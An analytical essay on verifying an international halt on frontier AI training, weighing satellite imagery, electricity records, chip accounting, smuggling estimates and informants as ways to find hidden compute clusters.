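Analysts can't see an underground data center's building in overhead images, so they can't compare its size with the size of its cooling equipment. The site still needs power and has to release heat, so some equipment usually remains at the surface. An analyst who noticed this equipment could estimate the heat load but might not be able to tell what was producing it. Excavation is also hard to miss while it is going on, though it could equally be for a mine, a tunnel or a military bunker.

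In a shared building, the cluster's cooling is mixed with that of a factory, laboratory or office, so the verifier has to notice that the site has somewhat more cooling than it should. If a factory gives off 20 MW of heat, a 5 MW cluster raises the total by 25% and a 1 MW cluster by only 5%. Both increases are smaller than the error in Epoch's estimates, which are often off by a factor of 1.4 even at known data centers. The verifier would need to know accurately how much heat the factory produces on its own, which is easier to learn from an engineer who has been inside than from an image.

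Data centers on the seabed hide the heat better but are hard to build and maintain. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined a cluster of 100,000 H100e that would draw 150 to 200 MW. They think a satellite would be unlikely to notice the warmer water except where the sea is shallow and calm. Listening for the machinery is slightly more promising, although it may be hard to tell what is making the noise.

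Repairs would be the owner's main obstacle. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions during one 54-day training run on about 16,000 chips, and many common faults in such clusters need someone to unplug a part or clean a connector. Microsoft's underwater test module drew 240 kW, so 150 MW would take more than 600 such modules.

Teague and colleagues expect radar images, which can be taken through cloud and at night, and ordinary photographs to be most useful for finding underwater data centers during construction and maintenance. Building the pressure vessels takes similar skills to building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do, in a small number of known shipyards. About 60 ships in the world lay cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the necessary power cables. These ships are commercial and carry transponders, so others can track them. Teague and colleagues think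 a state that wants to hide a cluster is more likely to choose an underground site or one disguised as other industry.

On land, too, the verifier's best chance of finding a data center may be in archived images, which are easier to obtain than new ones. An analyst who suspects a building can look back through the archive for the digging, the foundations, or the arrival of cooling equipment. Old images are much less helpful if someone moved the chips into an existing building.

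## Finding data centers through electricity use

Satellite images may show little sign of chips moved into an old warehouse, but the chips still need electricity. If the power comes from the public grid, the local utility has a record of how much the building uses and when. A verifier with access to these records would probably notice a 10 MW cluster, roughly 10,000 H100e, but might need more evidence to tell it from a factory. A 0.1 MW cluster looks like any other mid-sized customer in these records.

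### What the utility knows

A customer who wants 10 MW has to apply to the utility, which checks whether its lines can carry the load and usually installs or upgrades a transformer. This produces engineering files and contracts, often well before the first chip arrives. It also produces a substation that an analyst might spot in an image. A former factory may already have a large connection, in which case the first sign of a cluster would be a change in its meter readings.

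The pattern to look for, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, is high, steady use with little difference between day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night. A simple measure of steadiness is the load factor:

load factor = average power / highest power

A site's load factor is its average power draw divided by its peak draw. It is 40% for an office complex that averages 2 MW and peaks at 5 MW, and 80% for a cluster that averages 8 MW and peaks at 10 MW.

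Some data centers draw power less steadily than this. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for an association of grid engineers, describes an analysis of cloud data centers that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, carried out. Storage centers had fairly constant loads, while the loads of computing centers followed the daily rise and fall of demand on the whole grid. The power used by AI training varies a great deal from second to second, but a meter that records a total every 15 minutes averages this out.

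Electricity prices can help distinguish AI clusters from cryptocurrency mines, which also run day and night. Miners often shut down when power becomes expensive, while Meier and colleagues write that data centers mostly ignore the price because computing earns much more than cutting power use would save. A load that kept running through every price spike would be a better candidate for an AI cluster. The test isn't conclusive, because training can also stop and restart without much loss.

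Voltage dips on the grid can also help identify data centers, because many switch to backup power within moments. In *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), an engineer at the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) listed about 60 data center loads of 2 to 85 MW each, at 25 to 30 substations, that disappeared from the grid in one such incident. A verifier can therefore use utility records to pick out individual sites as small as 2 MW. Backup generators usually have to run for at least 20 to 30 minutes, so a customer whose load disappears during a dip and returns half an hour later probably has sensitive electronics and generators. Hospitals have both too, so the verifier would still need to check what the building is for.

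### Why 10 MW stands out and 0.1 MW doesn't

How useful a suspicious reading is depends on how many innocent customers have similar ones. Koopmanschap and Barten take their data center counts from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim:

| Cluster | Steady load | Data centers worldwide above this load | Other customers with similar loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | 335–1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
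| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Between the counts above and below | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | Mid-sized businesses, of which the United States alone has millions |

The first range is a 70% confidence interval. Koopmanschap and Barten think it was probably too low even in 2023, because the study missed many company-owned and Chinese data centers. The number has surely grown since.

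To find a 10 MW data center, a country's utilities could list every customer with a steady load of that size, and officials could look into each one. The list would be long in an industrial country, but most entries would be well-known plants with an obvious reason to use that much power. At 0.1 MW, false alarms would overwhelm the search, as they can with satellite images. For illustration, if 1% of a million such customers looked like data centers, inspectors would have 10,000 buildings to visit.

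Regulators also pay less attention to smaller loads. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission is considering new rules for large customers, which its current proceeding generally defines as those with a demand above 20 MW. A cluster of 10,000 H100e would draw less than that, so a verifier would have to ask utilities for data on customers that the grid's safety rules don't treat separately.

### Power swings during training

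A large training run makes the whole site's power demand rise and fall in a regular cycle, which most industrial loads don't do. The chips compute together, then exchange results, and they draw more power while computing. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, a study for the US Department of Energy, estimate that each cycle takes roughly 1 to 10 seconds. Breakdowns cause larger drops. Meier and colleagues estimate that one failed machine can stop a run and cut the active load by 30–50%, and that this can happen tens of times a day.

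*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates a power swing of 66.7 MW at the grid connection for 100,000 H100s. If the swing shrinks in proportion to the cluster, 10,000 chips would produce 6.7 MW and 1,000 chips 0.67 MW. These calculations assume that the chips work in perfect step. Power draw would swing less at a site running many separate jobs, because some jobs would be computing while others were exchanging results. With 100 equal jobs randomly out of step, the typical swing is only about 10 times that of one job.

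A field measurement from Virginia gives a better idea of what a utility can see. In July 2025, power on one of Dominion Energy's transmission lines began swinging by 10–15 MW after another line went out of service, and operators suspected that the grid had become unstable. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) traced the swings to one of the two connections of a data center rated at 100 MW. The load had been rising and falling about every 2.5 seconds since before the outage, but operators noticed only when the outage pushed most of the swing onto a single line.

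The swing was clear at the data center's own substation but faded quickly with distance. It spread over several lines and transformers, and the nearest power plant showed no relevant response. The pattern also changed over the year, so a verifier couldn't search for one fixed rhythm. In the summer of 2024 the load cycled about every 1.4 seconds, and later most often every 5 seconds, with each pattern lasting at least several days. Mishra and colleagues don't say what the data center was computing, so their data show that a utility can trace fast swings to a building, but not that it can recognize training.

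Ordinary control-room readings arrive every 1 to 5 seconds, too slowly to follow the swings accurately when they repeat every 2.5 seconds. Phasor measurement units, which most transmission utilities already have, report 30 to 120 times a second and can follow them well, but are less reliable for faster oscillations. In October 2024, a unit in Texas registered a 25 MW oscillation at 7.5 cycles a second from a cryptocurrency mine. A recorder that captured the full electrical waveform showed 50 MW at 23 cycles a second. The unit showed the wrong frequency because 30 reports a second can't represent anything above 15 cycles a second, and its filter halved the oscillation's measured size.

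The swings will probably become less useful for finding data centers, because grid operators want to limit them. Chatterjee and colleagues list several proposed limits. American Transmission Company, a Midwestern utility, would cap repeated swings at 25 MW, and ERCOT would cap repeated changes within five seconds at 10 MW. A site with 100,000 H100s would have to cut its calculated swing of 66.7 MW by 63% under the first limit and 85% under the second, while a cluster of 10,000 chips would already be below both. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) mentions smoothing such swings with energy storage on the grid side or by evening out each job's power draw inside the data center. Honest operators will adopt such measures to protect the grid, so a smooth load won't be evidence that nobody is training.

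### Measuring from outside the utility

Anyone with a wall socket can measure some electrical signals from the grid. The frequency of the alternating current is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, and it rises slightly when a large load disappears. On July 22, 2026, data centers in Northern Virginia suddenly cut their demand by about 3,000 MW after a line fault. Ting Labs, which has 1.4 million sensors connected to the American grid, says its devices recorded the disturbance across the whole Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves most of the eastern United States and Canada.

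The same physics rules out finding a small cluster this way. In the incident Bauer described, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of load and the frequency rose from 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz. Proportionally, losing 10 MW would raise it by 0.0003 Hz, far less than its normal variation from moment to moment. Averaging over many hours could bring out a weak swing if its rhythm stayed constant. Even then, the frequency alone would give little indication of where the load was.

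Local voltage disturbances narrow the search area somewhat. A Bloomberg analysis of household sensor data, described by CleanTechnica, found that more than half of the homes with the most distorted power were within 20 miles of significant data center activity. A circle with that radius covers about 3,300 square kilometers. The analysis is also weak evidence that sensors could find an unknown data center, because it started from a list of known ones, and these tend to cluster in places with a lot of other electrical equipment.

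### Cryptocurrency mines as a test

Cryptocurrency mines are the closest thing to a real test of this method. They fill ordinary buildings with computers, use power around the clock, and sometimes operate illegally. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the US Energy Information Administration identified 137 mines in the United States with an estimated total capacity of 10,275 MW.

That is an average of 75 MW per mine, and the largest have up to 500 MW. An average mine would use as much power as 75,000 H100e, so finding these sites is weak evidence that anyone could find a 1 MW cluster. Most of these businesses also had no reason to hide. We can't tell from the count how many mines the agency missed, or whether those were small.

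Illegal mines that steal electricity are a harder test in one way and an easier one in another. Their owners try to avoid attention, but theft leaves a gap in the utility's accounts:

unexplained energy = energy sent down a line − energy billed − expected losses

Suppose, for illustration, that a local line carries 5 MW and the utility knows its losses to within 1% of that, or 0.05 MW. The utility could then detect a cryptocurrency mine stealing 0.1 MW. But if the operators of a hidden AI cluster paid for its electricity, there would be no unexplained gap between the power supplied and the power billed, however large the cluster was. Utilities' success at detecting stolen power therefore doesn't carry over to violators who can afford to pay for it, as a state project could.

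China's experience is also discouraging. Some cryptocurrency mining continued after the government banned it in 2021, even though the state owns the main grid companies. The searches for illegal mines relied on local officials who may not have tried very hard, so the results probably understate what a determined government could find.

A verifier could run a better test before any halt begins. A utility could give analysts a year of meter records without customers' names, and the analysts would try to pick out the data centers. Comparing their answers with the real customer list would show what share of the data centers they found at each size and how many false alarms they raised. The share found would give the verifier the detection probability it needs to interpret a search that finds nothing.

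### Sites that generate their own power

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a violator can avoid the utility by generating electricity on site. They consider this relatively straightforward at any scale, and think policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generators may make on-site generation look normal.

Generators need fuel, however, and the amount is easy to estimate. A diesel generator produces roughly 4 kWh per liter, and a large road tanker carries about 30,000 liters. The table ignores the power needed for cooling:

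| Cluster | Load | Diesel per day | Tanker deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | 60,000 liters | Two a day |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | 6,000 liters | One every five days |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | 600 liters | One every seven weeks |

Two tankers a day for six months would be conspicuous at a building with no obvious need for fuel, but a delivery every seven weeks would not. Natural gas can arrive by pipeline without trucks, but the gas company meters it, so the verifier needs access to the company's records. A solar farm needs no fuel, but supplying an average of 10 MW in a sunny place takes batteries for the night and about 50 MW of panels, which cover 0.5 to 1 square kilometer.

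Generating power on site also makes the heat signature stronger. An engine that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity gives off the rest as heat. A site with a 10 MW cluster would therefore release about 25 MW of heat in total, two and a half times as much as one supplied by the grid. Analysts have counted gas turbines from the air at xAI's Colossus, though xAI was not trying to hide them.

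Repeated thermal images could show whether generators run constantly or only during emergencies. SatVu says a future group of satellites could revisit a site up to 20 times a day (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). If SatVu achieves this, a verifier could distinguish the backup generators that most data centers have from a power plant that runs a data center continuously. Clouds would still block some images.

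### Clusters behind a factory's meter

A cluster inside a large industrial plant is harder to find, because the plant already has a big connection and a good reason for using a lot of power. The verifier can compare its electricity use with what it makes:

unexplained load = metered load − (output per hour × energy needed per unit of output)

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that economists already use energy data to check economic statistics. Here the verifier would reverse the method and use production figures to check the energy data. Its precision depends on how well the verifier knows the plant's efficiency, which varies with the age of the equipment, the product and the weather. If the estimate could be off by 5% of the plant's load, an assumption for illustration, clusters below these sizes would go unnoticed:

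| Plant's own load | Uncertainty | Equivalent cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 1 MW | 1,000 H100e |
| 100 MW | 5 MW | 5,000 H100e |
| 500 MW | 25 MW | 25,000 H100e |

At 40% of peak speed, 25,000 H100e could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 180 days. That is well above the two lowest proposed training limits, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, but below the 10^27 FLOP limit in the other two proposals. Very large plants, such as aluminum smelters, therefore deserve more attention than their small number suggests.

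The comparison becomes much easier when production stops. If a 100 MW factory closes for maintenance and its meter still registers 6 MW, the verifier can ask what is using that power without knowing the factory's efficiency. Lighting, pumps and heating would account for some of it, but an engineer could list them in an afternoon. A smelter can't easily stop, so the verifier would need separate meters on its main circuits.

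### Who can read the meters

The stronger methods all depend on data that belongs to utilities. A government enforcing a halt on its own territory can order utilities to provide this data, so electricity records are well suited to finding private companies that break the rules. A foreign verifier can see the records only if the host state cooperates, and a host state that is running a secret project may also control the utility.

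*Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists two alternatives: obtaining grid data through espionage, and measuring activity on the grid with the verifier's own devices. Stolen records could be very valuable, but no one can plan an agreement around having them. The verifier's devices have to be near a site to detect a cluster of 10,000 H100e, so the verifier usually needs either permission to place them there or a suspicion about where to put them.

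National electricity statistics are too imprecise to reveal a hidden 10 MW cluster. The United States uses about 450 GW on average, so such a cluster would account for roughly 0.002% of the total, far below the error in any national energy balance.

The parties to a worldwide halt could agree to exchange lists of every grid connection above, say, 1 MW, with each one's monthly readings and stated purpose. A cheating state might leave out a connection or alter the readings. Inspectors could check for this by choosing substations at random, measuring the power on each outgoing line, and comparing the results with the list. The measurements would have to cover a full day or more, because a state warned of the visit could switch a cluster off for an hour. Some governments would refuse this exchange because the list would also show a rival where their weapons factories and military bases are.

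## Counting chips to bound what could be hidden

Images and electricity records help a verifier find buildings. A verifier can also start from the chips, by comparing how many manufacturers have made with how many owners have declared. This comparison, known as chip accounting, gives an upper limit on what anyone could be hiding:

largest possible hidden stock = chips produced − chips declared − chips destroyed or worn out

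The method resembles the IAEA's nuclear material accounting, except that chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them instead of measuring them. The result is a total without locations, so a gap of 100,000 chips could be one secret cluster or thousands of small purchases that nobody registered.

### What a 1% error could hide

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures that put the world's stock at 20.2 million AI "chips", but the unit is H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google's capacity as about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, which fits a total of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. The number of physical chips is different, since one of Google's newest chips in those figures counts as about 2.3 H100e. Epoch calculates these ratios from 8-bit performance, and using 16-bit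 performance would give similar ratios for most chips.

A 1% error in that total is 202,000 H100e, two and a half times the number needed to finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in 180 days. The table shows what different errors would allow if one project got all the missing chips and ran them at 40% of peak speed.

| Share of the stock missing from the count | H100e | FLOP in 180 days |
|---|---|---|
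| 1% | 202,000 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 0.1% | 20,200 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 0.01% | 2,020 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 0.001% | 202 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

A count accurate to 1% therefore could not rule out a run above 10^27 FLOP, the highest proposed limit. Ruling out a run of 10^24 FLOP would require losing track of fewer than one H100e in 100,000, which is hard to imagine for a product that companies buy, resell and scrap.

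Subtraction makes the problem worse, because small errors in two large numbers can be large relative to the difference between them. Suppose a verifier estimates that companies made 20.2 million H100e and that owners declared 20 million, with each figure accurate to 1% and the errors independent. The estimated gap is 200,000, but its uncertainty is about 284,000 (the square root of 202,000² + 200,000²), so the true gap could be zero or almost half a million.

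The verifier can avoid most measurement error by matching serial numbers instead of totals, though false records remain a danger. Every chip on a manufacturer's list then has to appear in a declaration, a record of destruction, or a list of chips not yet traced.

Chips that owners report as broken need the same scrutiny. If 5% of the stock had failed, for example, that would remove about a million H100e from the balance. Ignoring failures would make the limit on hidden chips too high, but accepting every reported failure may make it too low. Inspectors could require owners to hand over the broken chips or destroy them in front of a witness.

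### Untraced chips are not necessarily hidden

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns the world's chips to companies using sellers' accounts, analysts' estimates and company statements. The version that Koopmanschap and Barten cite breaks down like this:

| Owner | Million H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 | 78% |
| Chinese companies, as one group | 1.12 | 6% |
| All other owners | 3.36 | 17% |

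The last two rows make up the 4.5 million H100e that Epoch did not trace to a particular company, and most of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial use. The Chinese row covers American chips sold officially and chips made by Huawei. Epoch knows roughly how many there are, but has not estimated how many each Chinese company has.

The "other" row is similar. Epoch AI thinks most of the Nvidia chips in it may belong to smaller cloud companies, of which there are at least dozens. Government-backed computing projects in countries such as Canada, France and the UK brought in 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, and many of the chips they bought probably belong in this row too. Epoch also includes Tesla, which has publicly disclosed 120,000 H100e, in this row to keep its charts simple. A regulator with the power to demand answers could account for many of the chips in this row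 by writing to the companies.

The figures may also be slightly out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), Epoch found in April 2026 that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" row, which inflated that row and the world total by about 1 million H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say which version they used. If they used the earlier one, the corrected total is about 19.2 million and the corrected "other" row is about 2.4 million. The error was about as large as the million or so chips that they think might remain unaccounted for after more tracing.

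The stock has grown a great deal since then. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the total for the companies it covers, which implies a total of about 4.5 million. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that growth continued, companies sold another 22 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026, roughly doubling the stock. A 1% error in counting the stock would now be about 420,000 H100e.

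Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't show which buildings they are in. Epoch AI has named the owners of about 78% of the computing in these figures, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that it had identified the facilities housing only 15%. The ownership figures are themselves estimates. Epoch puts Google's own chips at between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100e, and that gap of 1.4 million is larger than the whole Chinese row.

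### Few factories, many buildings

A verifier with legal powers could do much better, because the supply chain for AI chips depends on very few companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make leading AI chips.

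These suppliers give the verifier several ways to check the same total. If each chip of a certain type needs eight stacks of memory, and the memory makers delivered 8 million stacks for it, nobody can have made more than a million of those chips. The packaging plant's records should show the same limit. To hide a large batch, a chipmaker would need matching false records from other companies, some of them in other countries.

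Inside the factory, the weak point in the count is that working chips can be reported as defective. If a plant makes a million chips and reports 20% as defective when the real share is 19%, 10,000 working chips go uncounted. Inspectors would need to test a sample of the rejects and watch the plant destroy them.

Public estimates of production are much cruder than factory records. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue by estimated chip prices, then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips, its two most recent generations at the time. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon. Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after new disclosures from Amazon,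 according to the sales data's *Changelog* (2026).

Revenue figures also exclude chips that a manufacturer has made but not sold. Nvidia's inventory at the end of 2025 was worth $21 billion, according to Epoch AI, or about 30% of its recent quarterly sales. Some of that is presumably parts and unfinished products, but a verifier would have to count the finished chips where they are stored.

Scher and Thiergart, both then at MIRI, recommend tracking chips ahead of searching for buildings for three related reasons:

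- A state could probably hide a site with 5,000 chips. It would need about 6 MW, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes.
- Most data centers contain no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that over 80% of data center power went to other computing. The share has probably fallen since, but inspecting every data center would still waste effort and would take inspectors into buildings that run classified government networks.
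- Chips come from a small number of factories, and they are closer to what an agreement wants to control.

They would still do both, and think that searching for buildings could work well if the only clusters that mattered had more than 50,000 chips. Chip accounts narrow the search for buildings. If the accounts leave at most 5,000 H100e missing, the verifier doesn't need to look for a hidden site of 50,000.

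### Following a chip after it leaves the factory

Tracking a new chip requires two sets of records. Each company that handles the chip, from the factory to the server assembler to the data center, records when it arrived and where it went next. A central registry lists the chip's owner and location, which the buyer and seller both update after a sale. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up such a registry in less than a year. Inspectors would check a random sample of entries, as they would at declared sites.

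Chips could also report their own location. In one design, a chip uses a secret cryptographic key to answer signals from servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time of the reply limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = 300,000 km per second × round-trip time / 2

A reply that arrives after 4 milliseconds shows that the device answering is within 600 km. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. The check works only if the key stays secret, because anyone who extracted it could have a different device answer. Nvidia's H100 has a key of this kind, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is secure against a capable state. In late 2024 they expected a reliable version to take two to four years. Adding a secure device to older chips might be quicker, but someone would have to find those chips first.

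Customs records allow a rougher check that doesn't need the owner's help. Epoch AI's *AI chips* combines them with data on domestic production and estimates that 72% of the AI computing sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips, discussed below, to China's official share gives about 9%. The two figures for China are close, but they cover different periods, so the match may be partly luck.

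Trade statistics are less useful for finding a particular shipment. Federal Reserve staff publish monthly figures for AI-related imports (Federal Reserve, 2026), but such categories are broad. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* notes that its product codes cover all processors, memory and computer assemblies, so they can't separate AI chips from the parts of an ordinary PC. A verifier would want the exporter's serial numbers attached to the customs form.

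With these records in one place, investigators can look for entries that do not fit together:

| Record | What it should match | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders | The buyer's space, power supply and customers | A buyer with nowhere to put the servers |
| Company registration | A real business that will use the chips | A new firm, or one that only passes orders on |
| Server makers' shipments | Servers installed at declared sites | Servers that left the assembler and never arrived |
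| Liquid cooling and fast network switches | The number of chips declared at that site | Equipment for a site with few or no declared chips |

Some of these have innocent explanations, such as a new company buying servers or a project running late. Cooling and network equipment also serves other kinds of computing, so evidence of it is best used to choose which site to question.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chips smuggled to China, describes cases that began with this sort of mismatch. American prosecutors charged employees of Supermicro, a server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through an intermediary. The prosecutors said the intermediary lacked the capacity to store or use all the servers it was buying. A verifier who compared its orders with its electricity contract would have had reason to ask where the servers were going.

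The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a small-scale example of chip accounting. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment containing the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The count does not show where the other 50,000 or so went, and nobody has proved in court that Megaspeed diverted any. In Epoch's model, anywhere from none to all of them could have reached China.

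In another reported case, a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that it triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. A manufacturer that already visits large customers could report what it sees to a verifier, if the agreement required it.

Small orders are harder to notice. One seller told reporters that companies bought 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. At 250 chips an order, 10,000 chips would take 40 orders. The registry would have to link buyers that share owners, addresses or bank accounts to find the total.

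### How many chips escaped export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so smuggling gives some idea of how many chips escape existing controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips to China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median would be about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

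Epoch reached it by estimating the same quantity in two ways, from the chips that left legal channels abroad and from the chips on sale in China:

| | Diversion abroad | Resale in China |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Indictments and press investigations | Reporters' contacts with sellers |
| Calculation | Reported chips, reduced for doubtful claims, divided by the share of smuggling detected | Number of sellers times chips per seller, divided by the share of chips that pass through sellers |
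| Median | 530,000 H100e | 700,000 H100e |
| 90% interval | 180,000–1.6 million | 230,000–2.3 million |

The reported cases of diversion add up to about 282,000 H100e, or about 43% of the final median. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90% of this, and ten smaller cases make up the rest. Most of these allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

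A rough version of Epoch's calculation shows that the result depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling authorities and journalists detect. Counting three quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the Megaspeed ones, the midpoints of Epoch's ranges, gives about 190,000 H100e. Reducing this by a fifth for inaccurate reporting leaves 150,000. If authorities and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 600,000, close to Epoch's 530,000. The total is 1.5 million if they detect 10% and 190,000 if they detect 80%.

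The detection rate of about a quarter comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it is little more than an educated guess when applied to chips. Epoch also gives two different ranges for the rate, 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note.

The resale estimate also relies on wide ranges. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. These ranges follow earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled that year, so the similarity between the two results is weak confirmation.

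Epoch got its final figure by averaging random draws from both estimates, with somewhat more weight on diversion. It acknowledges that averaging raises the median and narrows the interval. The two methods also share some cases, so their errors may not be independent, and the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range. It still seems likely that smuggling reached hundreds of thousands of H100e, because the reported cases alone total nearly 300,000.

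A worldwide halt might do better than export controls have. Under those controls, companies could legally sell advanced chips to buyers in many countries, and no registry tracked each chip. A chain of custody would have raised an alarm when a shipment didn't arrive. But a halt would remove a useful source of evidence. Reselling restricted chips is legal within China, so sellers there advertised and talked to reporters. If every country banned undeclared chips, sellers would have more reason to keep quiet, and a government that wanted chips for a secret project would not need to buy them on an open market.

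Delay is another difficulty. Prosecutors say $510 million of the Supermicro servers reached China in April and May 2025, but they did not bring charges until 2026. American officials had put a hold on shipments to the intermediary well before the charges. Catching a repeat smuggler often reveals earlier deliveries, which helps correct the accounts, but a 180-day training run could have finished in the meantime.

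The study also leaves out chips abroad that Chinese companies rent through cloud services, a practice American rules generally allow. Under a worldwide halt, these chips would sit at declared sites, and the verifier would have to check what the renters were running.

### Old chips and chipmakers that refuse inspectors

Tracking new chips doesn't account for the chips people already own. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of these in 2024, so a verifier would have to build one from years of sales, including resales between companies that may no longer exist. Rapid growth makes this easier. If the stock grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, about 84% of it is less than two years old, and the sellers should still have the invoices. But rapid growth also means that each quarter of delay adds millions of H100e that nobody tracked from the factory.

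The list of products could be incomplete too. Epoch AI counts dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which provide most of the world's AI computing, but leaves out smaller makers and gaming chips. A verifier using the same list would not know how many of the omitted chips were missing, however carefully it accounted for the rest.

Production inside an uncooperative state is a more serious gap, because it keeps adding chips. China is the obvious example, although it might well cooperate with a halt it had helped design. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing there. Voronoi puts Huawei's shipments at 132,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025. That was only 3% of the total, but the same pace would add 528,000 a year. If outsiders could estimate annual shipments only to within a factor of 1.5, as Epoch typically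 does for chip sales, the true number could be anywhere from 350,000 to 790,000.

Public data on where such chips go are also sparse. The Federal Reserve treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers have verified. A cautious verifier would have to treat every chip that left an uninspected factory as possibly hidden until it turned up at a declared site. At Huawei's late-2025 pace, that would add 44,000 H100e a month to the amount that could be hidden.

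Records of imported memory and manufacturing equipment would narrow the range, as long as the state couldn't make these itself. Secret factories are a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert plant for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex, and they expect that even a simpler plant would be easier to find than the data centers it could supply. Scher and Thiergart also think that tracking lithography machines could prevent secret production for years, but they warn that highly capable AI systems might find ways to make advanced chips without those machines.

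## Informants, intelligence and inspections on suspicion

If chip accounts, images and electricity records don't show where 5,000 missing H100e are, the people who bought, installed or ran the chips could still tell the verifier. A technician can report a cluster of 500 chips as easily as one of 50,000, so a witness is useful even when a building is too small to stand out. The verifier's chances of finding the chips this way depend on how many people know about them, whether any of those people will talk, and whether they can safely reach someone who will act.

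### How many people a hidden project needs

Published credits for existing models are a starting point for estimating how many people a secret project would need. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Scher and colleagues list some smaller Chinese teams, including 199 people for DeepSeek-V3 and 168 for Kimi K2. Companies compile these credits differently. The lists usually leave out people who build data centers or supply equipment, and they include some staff a secret project could do without. Scher and colleagues cite David Luan, who led an Amazon research lab, as saying there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

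The table gives rough, illustrative estimates for a hidden project lasting about a year.

| | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 10 MW | 1 MW | 0.1 MW |
| Researchers and engineers | 100–200 | 50–100 | 15–40 |
| Chip buyers, finance and legal staff | 10–30 | 5–15 | 2–5 |
| Builders, electricians and suppliers | 150–400 | 30–80 | 5–15 |
| Technicians and guards | 40–80 | 15–30 | 5–10 |
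| Managers and officials | 15–30 | 10–20 | 5–10 |
| Total | 315–740 | 110–245 | 32–80 |

From the largest cluster to the smallest, power falls by a factor of 100 but the number of people only by a factor of about 10. The size of a research team depends more on the difficulty of the work than on the number of chips. Some other jobs also need a minimum number of people, however little power the building uses. Staffing one guard post for all 168 hours of the week, for example, takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness.

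Real projects show a similar pattern. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800 chips, while Meta used about 16,000 H100s for its largest Llama 3 model. DeepSeek had about an eighth of Meta's peak computing capacity, but its contributor list was more than a third as long. This is only one pair of companies, and they may not have counted contributors in the same way.

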